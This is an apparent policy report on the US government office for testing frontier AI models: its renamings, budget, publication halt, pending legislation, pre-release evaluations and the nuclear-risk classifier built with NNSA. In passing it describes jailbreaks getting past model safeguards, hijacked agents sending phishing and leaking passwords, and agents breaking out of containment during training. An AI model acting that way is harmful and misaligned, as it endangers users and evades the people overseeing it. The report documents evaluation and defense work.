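Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head and kept his main job. He was still acting head on 8 November, and had by then led the office for longer than Fall had. CAISI's work rests on voluntary agreements, so this turnover matters more than it would at a regulator, which companies have to deal with whoever runs it. Companies share unreleased models with CAISI partly because they trust the people there, and in 2026 they could not know who would be in charge three months later.

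### The missing page and the halt to publication

Six days after the three agreements were announced, the Commerce Department's web page about them was gone. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that visitors on Monday 11 May found an error message and that the link later redirected to CAISI's site. The page had described how the companies would submit new models for review of cyber vulnerabilities, possible military misuse and other national security flaws, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Commerce did not explain the removal. It seems to have affected only what the public could read, because CAISI went on testing models and news services had already distributed the press release.

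On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out EO 14409. That order, issued on 2 June, covers cyber reviews of frontier models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the article, the instruction came amid worry that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government. The Journal's unnamed sources said some officials believed the order was giving a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

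There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a public ranking of models by their skill at breaking into networks could help criminals choose one. But CAISI had also been publishing comparisons of American and Chinese models, and the case for openness is stronger for these because businesses deciding whether to adopt a Chinese model need to know its flaws. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made this point in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, citing CAISI's published findings about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also praised the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together and, "to the extent possible", to let CAISI publish.

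In August, Khanna made a narrower complaint, citing reports that CAISI had stopped publishing the part of its evaluations that covered Chinese models' censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study both and publish the results "as appropriate". That qualifier probably protects the administration from the charge of ignoring its own plan, but a Republican and a Democrat had now objected to CAISI's silence within two months of each other.

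The halt was partial. In July CAISI and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which Khanna's letter quotes. In October the office, under a new name, issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. It wrote them with the NSA and CISA, ExecutiveGov reported, and they range from watching for unexpected activity to confirming containment before the agents resume work. The AP therefore overstated the halt in November when it said the office "has stopped publishing its research." The office stopped publishing most of its reports on individual models, which outsiders would need to check whether a developer had ignored a warning.

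No clause in NSM-25 required AISI to publish its findings about a particular model. The office had published them by custom, so NSM-25 would not have prevented officials from ending the practice with an instruction.

### The third name

The new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), followed an executive order that required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. NIST applied the same rule to its general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which had its new title by 30 September 2026. This renaming seems to have changed only the vocabulary, whereas the change from AISI to CAISI came with a new mission and a new assignment from the Secretary.

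### Money and staff

The AP puts the office's budget at $10 million a year, and Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026. Both are right, but only Transformer's figure includes a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and the AP uses that figure. Transformer adds $5 million, this year's half of a $10 million loan that the office is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology.

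Without the loan, the office has the same budget ceiling that Congress set for fiscal year 2024, when the office had no agreements with companies for most of the year. The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American office's regular budget, or almost six times its budget with the loan, and more than three times its staff.

The office has a small staff, whose technical talent Transformer describes as some of the strongest in Washington. Transformer names Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, as the head of AI safety. The AP reports departures but gives no number. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026, besides testing models, the office was developing ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data, helping the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems,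 and preparing standards for AI agents.

### An informal line to the White House

In its November article, the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The evidence is thin. It comes from two former government officials who knew about the conversations and spoke anonymously, and the article does not identify the office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

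Critics told the AP that the arrangement could let political staff alter or mute the office's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center saw a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

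Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of 2026 give this view some support. When the administration decided whether companies could release their most powerful models, it consulted CAISI only marginally, and the people who could reach the President had the influence. A technical office that nobody has to listen to may well do better with direct access to the White House than with a chain of command through NIST and the Commerce Department.

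The office also had little independence to lose. CAISI is an office inside NIST that no statute protects, although the AP calls it "an independent division" of Commerce. By the Post's account, the White House had already removed one director in April. In June administration officials stopped its reports. At both times, the office formally answered only to Commerce.

The office already had a connection to the White House through the yearly report that NSM-25 required, but that was a formal document with set contents, and an informal arrangement leaves no such record. If a White House aide asked for a softer conclusion about a model, nobody outside would know, and with the public reports halted, nobody could compare the conclusion with an earlier one. The hopeful reading would be more convincing if the office had gained something from the change, but in early November it had no permanent director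 and no larger budget. It also had a rival in the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate the government's dealings with "Super Intelligence Companies", among others, as the Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force's job overlaps with the office's contact role, and the force reports directly to the President and his chief of staff.

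### A bill to put the office into law

Congress could settle much of this by writing the office into a statute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed doing so in the Great American AI Act, a draft they released on 4 June 2026. FedScoop reported that it would authorize $100 million a year for the office for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The draft would also block many state AI laws for three years, which reduced its support among Democrats. The sponsors then split it into separate bills.

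The AI Security and Innovation Act is the bill that concerns the office. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June, and the House science committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The table compares the present position with the mid-June draft of the bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026).

| | Late 2026 | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Commerce Secretary's decision | A statute that expires after five years |
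| Name | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to regulate | None | None |
| Publishing assessments of models | Largely halted since June | The director may publish, but needs a company's consent to disclose its information |
| Access to the White House | Informal reporting, according to the AP | A place in White House discussions of AI policy, and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council |
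| Money | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus the loan | Up to $20 million a year, if Congress appropriates it |

The bill would give the office a legal right to the White House access that, on the hopeful reading, informal reporting would provide. The director could send an assessment to the National Security Council without asking the Secretary first. But the bill does not protect the director from dismissal, so a White House that disliked the assessments could still remove the director, as it reportedly removed Burns.

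The director would decide whether to publish, but the consent rule could limit that choice a great deal. An assessment of an unreleased American model depends on what the developer hands over, so the developer might be able to veto most of the report. The office would need no such consent for a Chinese model that anyone can download, so it might end up publishing mainly about foreign models. The bill also bars every level of government from using a company's information to regulate the activity that information relates to, which should make companies more willing to share and the results less useful to regulators.

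The bill would also change how NSM-25 divides the work. The memorandum reserved nuclear risk for the Department of Energy and gave the classified cyber tests to the NSA. The bill would require the office's director to set up voluntary agreements for both classified and unclassified evaluations, and it lists nuclear and radiological threats alongside cyber, chemical and biological ones. The director would have to consult the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but the bill does not assign any of them its own field. The office has little money and no nuclear weapons scientists, so it would still need the other agencies to do much of the work, and the bill leaves those arrangements to be negotiated.

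Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially paid technical experts, but withdrew both, telling the committee it was too early to know the right amount. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that stops bills from authorizing more than a set ceiling, which was then $20 million for this office. It says the rule blocked such amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but the House Science Committee lists the $100 million amendment as offered and withdrawn. Members added some duties by voice vote, including standards for AI agents and the study of AI systems that do AI research on their own.

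The bill also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the office out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of Commerce altogether, to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's purpose of promoting economic growth could conflict with ensuring safety. The Department of Energy has secure laboratories and supercomputers, but if the office moved there, it would have to rebuild its position as companies' first point of contact.

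*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that neither this bill nor the committee's other AI bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was reworking a companion bill on safety rules for frontier models and might go ahead without Obernolte. If the present Congress ends in early January 2027 without passing the AI Security and Innovation Act, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

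The new Congress will also have a very different approach to consider. On 10 November Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make pre-release reviews compulsory. Commerce would write the regulations, but developers would have to give their models to the NSA, which would have 30 days to review each one and could take 30 more. A developer could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the agency missed its deadline.

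## Open testing of frontier models

NSM-25 gave AISI until 22 April 2025 to test at least two frontier models before their release, issue guidance for developers, and develop or recommend benchmarks of general ability. AISI nearly met the testing requirement and got as far as a second draft of the guidance. Its published evaluations did not include its own benchmarks until that September, when it had already become CAISI.

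The two tests AISI published covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic released the new Sonnet on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so on a strict reading only o1, released on 5 December, counts towards the required two. The memorandum also called for tests of chemical weapons risk and of a model's ability to carry out malicious acts by itself. Neither published test had a separate chemical part, and the testers looked at autonomy only indirectly, by letting the models work unaided on hacking and programming tasks. AISI may have run other tests by April 2025 without publishing them, in which case it could have met the order in full.

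### The joint tests of Sonnet and o1

AISI worked on both models with the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and each institute ran its own tests. The institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyber operations, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards.

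In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the procedure in a technical report on Sonnet. The testers' software sent the model its task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model wrote some reasoning and proposed an action, such as a command to run. The software ran the command inside an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back. The cycle repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

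Before the full run, the testers tried the model on practice tasks and fixed any prompts or tools that were holding it back, because a low score might otherwise have reflected only a poor setup. When o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, they changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They warned that a version of o1 better suited to tools might still score higher.

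They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with all four of those models.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level cyber challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine learning model (100% = the best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
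| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. The testers measured uncertainty by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American cyber challenges, or 32.5%. If each challenge counts as either solved or unsolved, the standard error is √(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40), or about 7 percentage points. The best reference model solved 14, a difference too small to show which model is better. The evidence for o1's lead is stronger, because o1 solved every challenge that any reference model had solved and three more in cryptography.

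Scores also changed between the two reports in ways that differences between the models can't explain. All four of o1's reference models had appeared in the Sonnet test, where the highest published score on the British apprentice-level challenges was 36%. In the o1 report a month later, one of the four scored 46%. On the American machine learning tasks, Sonnet scored 57% in the first report, but the best of the four reference models scored 49% in the second. The testers may not have run every model on every test each time, or they may have changed the agents or the tasks. Either way, scores from the two reports aren't directly comparable.

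AISI tested biology skills with part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research. The testers preferred it to textbook questions, on which models already did about as well as experts. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below PhD-level experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With software for handling DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts and the other models on questions about those sequences. Tools also helped o1 on sequence questions, and in other categories it did about as well as the best reference models. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

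The most worrying result was that both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Most of the publicly known jailbreaks that AISI tried worked. The British testers, who also used jailbreaks of their own, could get past the safeguards "routinely". Both institutes noted that other models had the same weakness.

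### What the testers could not show

Both institutes said only that they had access for a "limited period" before release. AISI announced its agreement with Anthropic on 29 August, less than eight weeks before the new Sonnet came out, so it probably had the model for less time than that. The developers received the findings before release. The public got the Sonnet findings on 19 November, four weeks after the model went on sale, and the o1 findings on 18 December, thirteen days after that model did.

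In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested only a few kinds of ability, on a version that Anthropic might still change, and had spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it. Someone with more money could give the model more attempts, and users would have months to find better prompts and new jailbreaks.

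All of these limits, except possible later changes to the model, make the tests likely to understate what a determined user could get the model to do. A high score on a dangerous task was therefore more reliable evidence of the model's ability than a low one. But the testers could not have judged from even a high score how likely an attack was, since that also depends on who wants to carry one out and what else they need.

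The comparisons between companies had other weaknesses. The testers had tuned their agents for the two versions of Sonnet to catch any large jump in the new model's abilities, so a small lead over OpenAI's models could come from the tuning. They also gave every model the same number of attempts regardless of cost, so the results don't show a buyer how the models compare for the same money.

### The turn to Chinese models

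From September 2025, the office's main published evaluations were of Chinese models. CAISI first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

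On capability, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". That fairly describes DeepSeek's gap to GPT-5 in cyber tasks, but not every comparison CAISI had made. In December 2025 CAISI published scores on eight benchmarks alongside its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on all eight. But V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, on six of them and lost to it only on the two cyber benchmarks. Gpt-oss is the natural American alternative to DeepSeek for a business that wants to run a model on its own computers.

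Kimi K2 Thinking was a modest improvement on V3.1, though it had the highest score of any model in the table on one set of mathematics problems. CAISI also measured censorship by counting how often a model's answers agreed with Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers did so about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

CAISI next tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. It was also the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed by then, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

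In its 2026 reports, CAISI based such comparisons on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method uses data on which models solved which tasks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. CAISI can then compare models that did not all take the same tests. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time.

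CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that Chinese model level with GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and on cyber tasks with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. Its safeguards depended heavily on how the request was worded. GLM-5.2 refused most questions with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack.

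The most realistic of the published tests came later that July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. However, the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

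Moonshot had released Kimi K3 only a week earlier and had not yet published its weights. The way the company hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark.

The official reason for the change of subject was that Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. Such tests were also easier to arrange. CAISI could download GLM-5.2's weights and run them on its own cloud servers without Z.ai's consent. The two July reports came out after officials had told CAISI to pause public reports, so the pause evidently did not cover all work on Chinese models.

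Oddly, this made the reports on Chinese models a good public source for the office's view of American ones. The GLM-5.2 report gives scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions with system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer could not have done. But the report does not assess the American models separately or show whether CAISI thought any of them needed better protection.

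### The benchmarks

The benchmark order let AISI either build its own tests or recommend tests built by others. In 2024 it used public benchmarks such as LAB-Bench, which is not quite the same as recommending them. By September 2025 CAISI had built private benchmarks with universities and other agencies. By July 2026 it had its own tests in programming, hacking and mathematics, which cover much of what the memorandum called for.

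The table gives some of the scores from the GLM-5.2 report.

| Benchmark | Who made it | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on flaws in a browser component | Carnegie Mellon, public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | CAISI, public | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting software in another programming language | CAISI, private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
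| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | OpenAI, public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| SMT 2025: competition mathematics | CAISI, public | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

PortBench shows why a government tester might keep a benchmark private. If questions and answers are online, a model may have seen them during training. GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark and 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI made itself and no model could have trained on. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The two benchmarks test different skills, so earlier exposure to the public questions may explain only part of the gap.

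The mathematics tests no longer distinguish between the best models. CAISI used three sets, and all five models it listed scored at least 95% on each. If the office had formally recommended these tests in April 2025, as the memorandum allowed, it would have had to replace them within about a year.

### The unfinished guidance

AISI drafted its guidance for developers before the memorandum. NIST published the draft in July 2024 as *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), to help developers evaluate and reduce risks. The voluntary guidance asked them to consider how someone might misuse a model, plan for that, protect the model against theft, and measure the risk. It also asked them to address the risk before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and be open about what they had done.

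A second draft followed in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term. It added detail on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse. Public comment ran until 15 March, which left AISI a little over five weeks to finish by the memorandum's deadline. It is unclear whether NIST issued a final version.

Finalizing AISI's guidance mattered because other duties in the memorandum depended on it. CISA was to apply the guidance in its work on critical infrastructure, and agencies that released their own models trained largely on biological or chemical data were to adopt AISI's safety guidance once it was out. An agency could reasonably wait for the final text before changing its practices, and if none appeared, the duty never took effect. For companies, which did not have to follow either version, a detailed public draft arguably did most of the good a final text would have done.

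### More than 40 evaluations

In May 2026 NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations but did not list them. By then CAISI and its predecessor had published work focused mainly on testing seven models: Sonnet, o1, Kimi K2 Thinking and four DeepSeek models, including V4 Pro. If each model counts as one evaluation, NIST's total includes more than 30 others.

Some of the remainder is easy to guess. The DeepSeek comparison required CAISI to run four American models, and Anthropic has described government tests of its safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. But NIST has not explained whether running GPT-5 as a yardstick for DeepSeek counts as an evaluation of GPT-5, or whether repeated tests of one model count separately. The total averages about two evaluations a month since the August 2024 agreements. A small office could manage that if many were automated runs of existing benchmarks, but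 it would be much harder if each resembled the Sonnet test.

Outsiders cannot check which companies' models make up most of the total, which dangers the testers looked for, or how often they found something serious enough to warn a developer. AISI's yearly report to the President under NSM-25 should have covered much of this, but the memorandum did not require anyone to publish it.

### How other agencies take part

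AISI created the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024, less than four weeks after the memorandum. In US AISI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute presented it as a way of putting the memorandum's government-wide approach into practice. AISI chaired it, and the first members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
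- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security and its cyber agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund and carry out medical research.

By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies, with CAISI in charge.

Agencies can lend staff to a test. For o1, experts from the NSA and CISA helped AISI with the cyber evaluations, and experts from NIH and Homeland Security helped with biology. Agencies can also give feedback without running tests themselves, and CAISI regularly collects it through the taskforce. Beyond testing individual models, taskforce members were to jointly develop new benchmarks, assess national security risks and hold red-teaming exercises, contributing their own equipment and expertise.

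The o1 test shows why the taskforce is useful. When OpenAI released the model, the NSA's deadline for its own classified testing was more than two months away, but NSA experts could already help AISI with an open test. The taskforce also gave AISI access to biologists at NIH, which had no part in the memorandum's testing scheme. It covers nuclear security, which AISI could not test itself, and conventional military capabilities, which were not on the memorandum's list of risks to test.

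Chairing the taskforce did not give AISI authority over the other members. The taskforce gave AISI and the NSA a place to argue about whether a model is dangerous, but the public announcement describes no separate budget and no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

### Whether the tests changed any model

When US AISI signed its first agreements, it said it planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on "potential safety improvements" to their models. The best evidence that this feedback worked comes from the companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Anthropic gave the US and UK governments several early versions of the system, including versions protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models came out. Government testers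 found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, and Anthropic says the work helped it strengthen its defences.

OpenAI also reported, in September 2025, that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with a hijacking attack to take over the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

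The sceptical case starts with Sonnet, which Anthropic released after both institutes had broken through its safeguards and given the company their findings. Anthropic may have fixed some of the weaknesses first, but its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* presents the joint testing as part of its work with outside experts and names no resulting change. OpenAI wrote even less about the testing of o1. Its system card, a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks, mentions the government tests but says they were "not included in this report".

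Companies also have an interest in describing cooperation with the government as productive, and outsiders cannot compare the safeguards before and after testing. Anthropic credits the American and British testers together, so it is hard to know how much CAISI contributed. NIST mentions "voluntary product improvements" but gives no example.

On balance, the companies' claims about safeguards are credible. Jailbreaks and software flaws are specific faults that a developer can reproduce and repair, and Anthropic would have had little reason to keep supplying new versions for testing if the first rounds had been useless. This evidence does not show that a test led either company to retrain a model or remove a dangerous ability. The known fixes are to the protections around a model, which anyone who stole the weights could remove.

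The testers depend on companies for access, and a company that has cooperated before can still refuse. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites a Financial Times story. Less than two years earlier, the institute had tested Anthropic's new Sonnet with AISI.

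## Nuclear, chemical and biological testing at the Department of Energy

NNSA began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risk in April 2024, six months before NSM-25 gave the agency that job. By August 2025, NNSA and Anthropic had built a filter to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear topics. Much less is public about testing for chemical and biological risks, which the memorandum assigned to three agencies.

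### Why a developer can't grade the answers

Suppose a model gives three conflicting answers to a question about nuclear weapon design, and public sources support none of them. An engineer at the company that built the model can't tell whether all three are wrong or one matches classified information. A scientist with a security clearance at an NNSA laboratory can tell, but isn't allowed to inform the engineer, because confirming the right answer would disclose restricted data. The company could therefore test its own model for months without learning how dangerous it is.

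A company that wants to block dangerous conversations has a similar problem, because it needs to recognize them and the best warning signs may also be secret. Anthropic described evaluating nuclear risks as "challenging for a private company acting alone".

Open tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge carry some of the same risk. A grader who knows the true answers can reveal classified information even when the questions are unclassified, for example by rejecting an answer that matches every textbook.

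### What the memorandum asked NNSA to build

The White House wanted NNSA to draw on restricted data and classified information about threats, and to combine automated evaluations with questioning by experts. In an automated evaluation, software asks the model a fixed set of questions and scores the replies, so testers can quickly run the same test on every new model and compare the results. These tests go out of date, which is presumably why DOE had to keep updating them. An expert takes longer but can follow up on a half-right answer, try again after a refusal, and find problems that the fixed questions miss.

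NNSA also had to obtain the models. Before a company hands over a private model, it and NNSA have to agree on who may copy the weights, whether NNSA may fine-tune the model, and what happens to the copy afterwards. The 30 days for a first evaluation started only when NNSA had the model, so even three months of negotiation would not have counted towards them.

DOE's yearly assessment for the President also had to judge whether the test methods were good enough. The first assessment was due on 21 July 2025, and Trump rescinded the memorandum before the second was due a year later. It is unclear whether DOE sent the first. The memorandum did not require publication, and DOE would probably have classified much of the assessment, so it could have met the deadline without the public seeing a copy.

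### The agreement with Commerce

DOE and Commerce had settled much of the division two months before Biden signed NSM-25. Under the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with NIST, which received its last signature on 22 August 2024, DOE intended to lead both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats. Commerce intended to lead unclassified tests for other threats, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of control. NSM-25 gave the two departments almost the same roles.

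The agreement is more specific than NSM-25 on some practical points. Commerce would lead negotiations with companies over access to models, for DOE's tests as well as its own. DOE would formally brief ("read in") Commerce staff on secret results where appropriate, provided they had clearances and a need to know. NSM-25's rule on sharing results does not mention such briefings.

The agreement creates no binding obligations and transfers no money, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice. But it cites the departments' own statutes as its authority and runs for five years, to August 2029, so it did not lapse automatically when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 or rescinded NSM-25.

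The departments had planned to announce the agreement within 30 days of signing. They announced it on 30 October, six days after NSM-25, in the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

### Testing Claude in secret

NNSA experts tested whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for purposes such as developing weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, the month of NSM-25's deadline for a nuclear testing capability.

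Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the pilot's tests of the model were still going on when Axios reported on them that November. At least some of the testing therefore came too late to influence the release, but it could still help Anthropic improve its defences and help NNSA learn how to run such tests.

In its August 2025 account of the project, Anthropic did not disclose how much nuclear help NNSA's testers got from the models. That information may be classified, and Anthropic may know only part of it.

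NNSA dealt with Anthropic directly from the start, before AISI had signed any agreement with the company. Even in its August 2025 account, Anthropic does not mention AISI or CAISI, and it invites other developers to build similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". NSM-25 allowed such direct contact, but Anthropic, at least, could already reach the government's nuclear experts and may not have needed AISI, the office that was supposed to introduce them.

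### The nuclear classifier

After about a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic began to work on defences. With the national laboratories, they built a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, much as a spam filter does. This one separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as energy, medicine or policy. They developed it in four steps:

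1. NNSA drew on its testing to write a list of warning signs, at a level of classification that let it share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Using examples from NNSA, Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
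4. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA did not have to reveal classified information, and Anthropic did not have to show a nuclear weapons agency what its customers had typed. Anthropic considered these limits on what the two organizations could share harder to overcome than any technical problem.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it missed the other 5.2%. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

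These figures give a rough breakdown of the test prompts. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed worrying prompt. If *h* is the share of prompts that were worrying, then 5.2% × *h* = 3.8%, so *h* is about 73%. Out of 300 prompts, about 220 would be worrying and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the worrying ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. Even if the true rate were 3.7%, a test of 80 would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty, because 0.963⁸⁰ is about 0.05. Even a low rate matters because nearly all real conversations are harmless. If Anthropic checked a million conversations, ten of them dangerous, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch nine or ten dangerous conversations.

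The figures may also overstate the classifier's performance, because Anthropic does not describe holding back any prompts for a final test. If it used the same prompts to improve and test the classifier, the score would be higher than on new prompts.

To Anthropic, the test suggested that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussion. But soon after real use began, when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Another tool then reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly identified them as harmless.

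The classifier also caught the deliberately worrying prompts that Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running, sent as part of their routine work. This is better evidence than the artificial test in one respect, because the red-teamers had not written their prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic gave no count of these prompts and no error rates for real traffic. It was running the classifier experimentally on an unstated percentage of conversations, so only other safeguards could have caught a dangerous conversation outside that sample.

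Despite these doubts, the classifier is the clearest public example of a government test leading to a new safeguard. In the cases described earlier, government testers found faults in products and safeguards that companies had already built, whereas for the classifier NNSA supplied knowledge that Anthropic could not lawfully have obtained by itself.

### Speed, staff and money

A year of work with one company does not show that NNSA could test a new model within 30 days. In an undated funding request, the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, NNSA says that its limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". NSM-25 had called for DOE to develop "rapid" tests, so when NNSA wrote the request, it evidently did not think it had what the memorandum called for.

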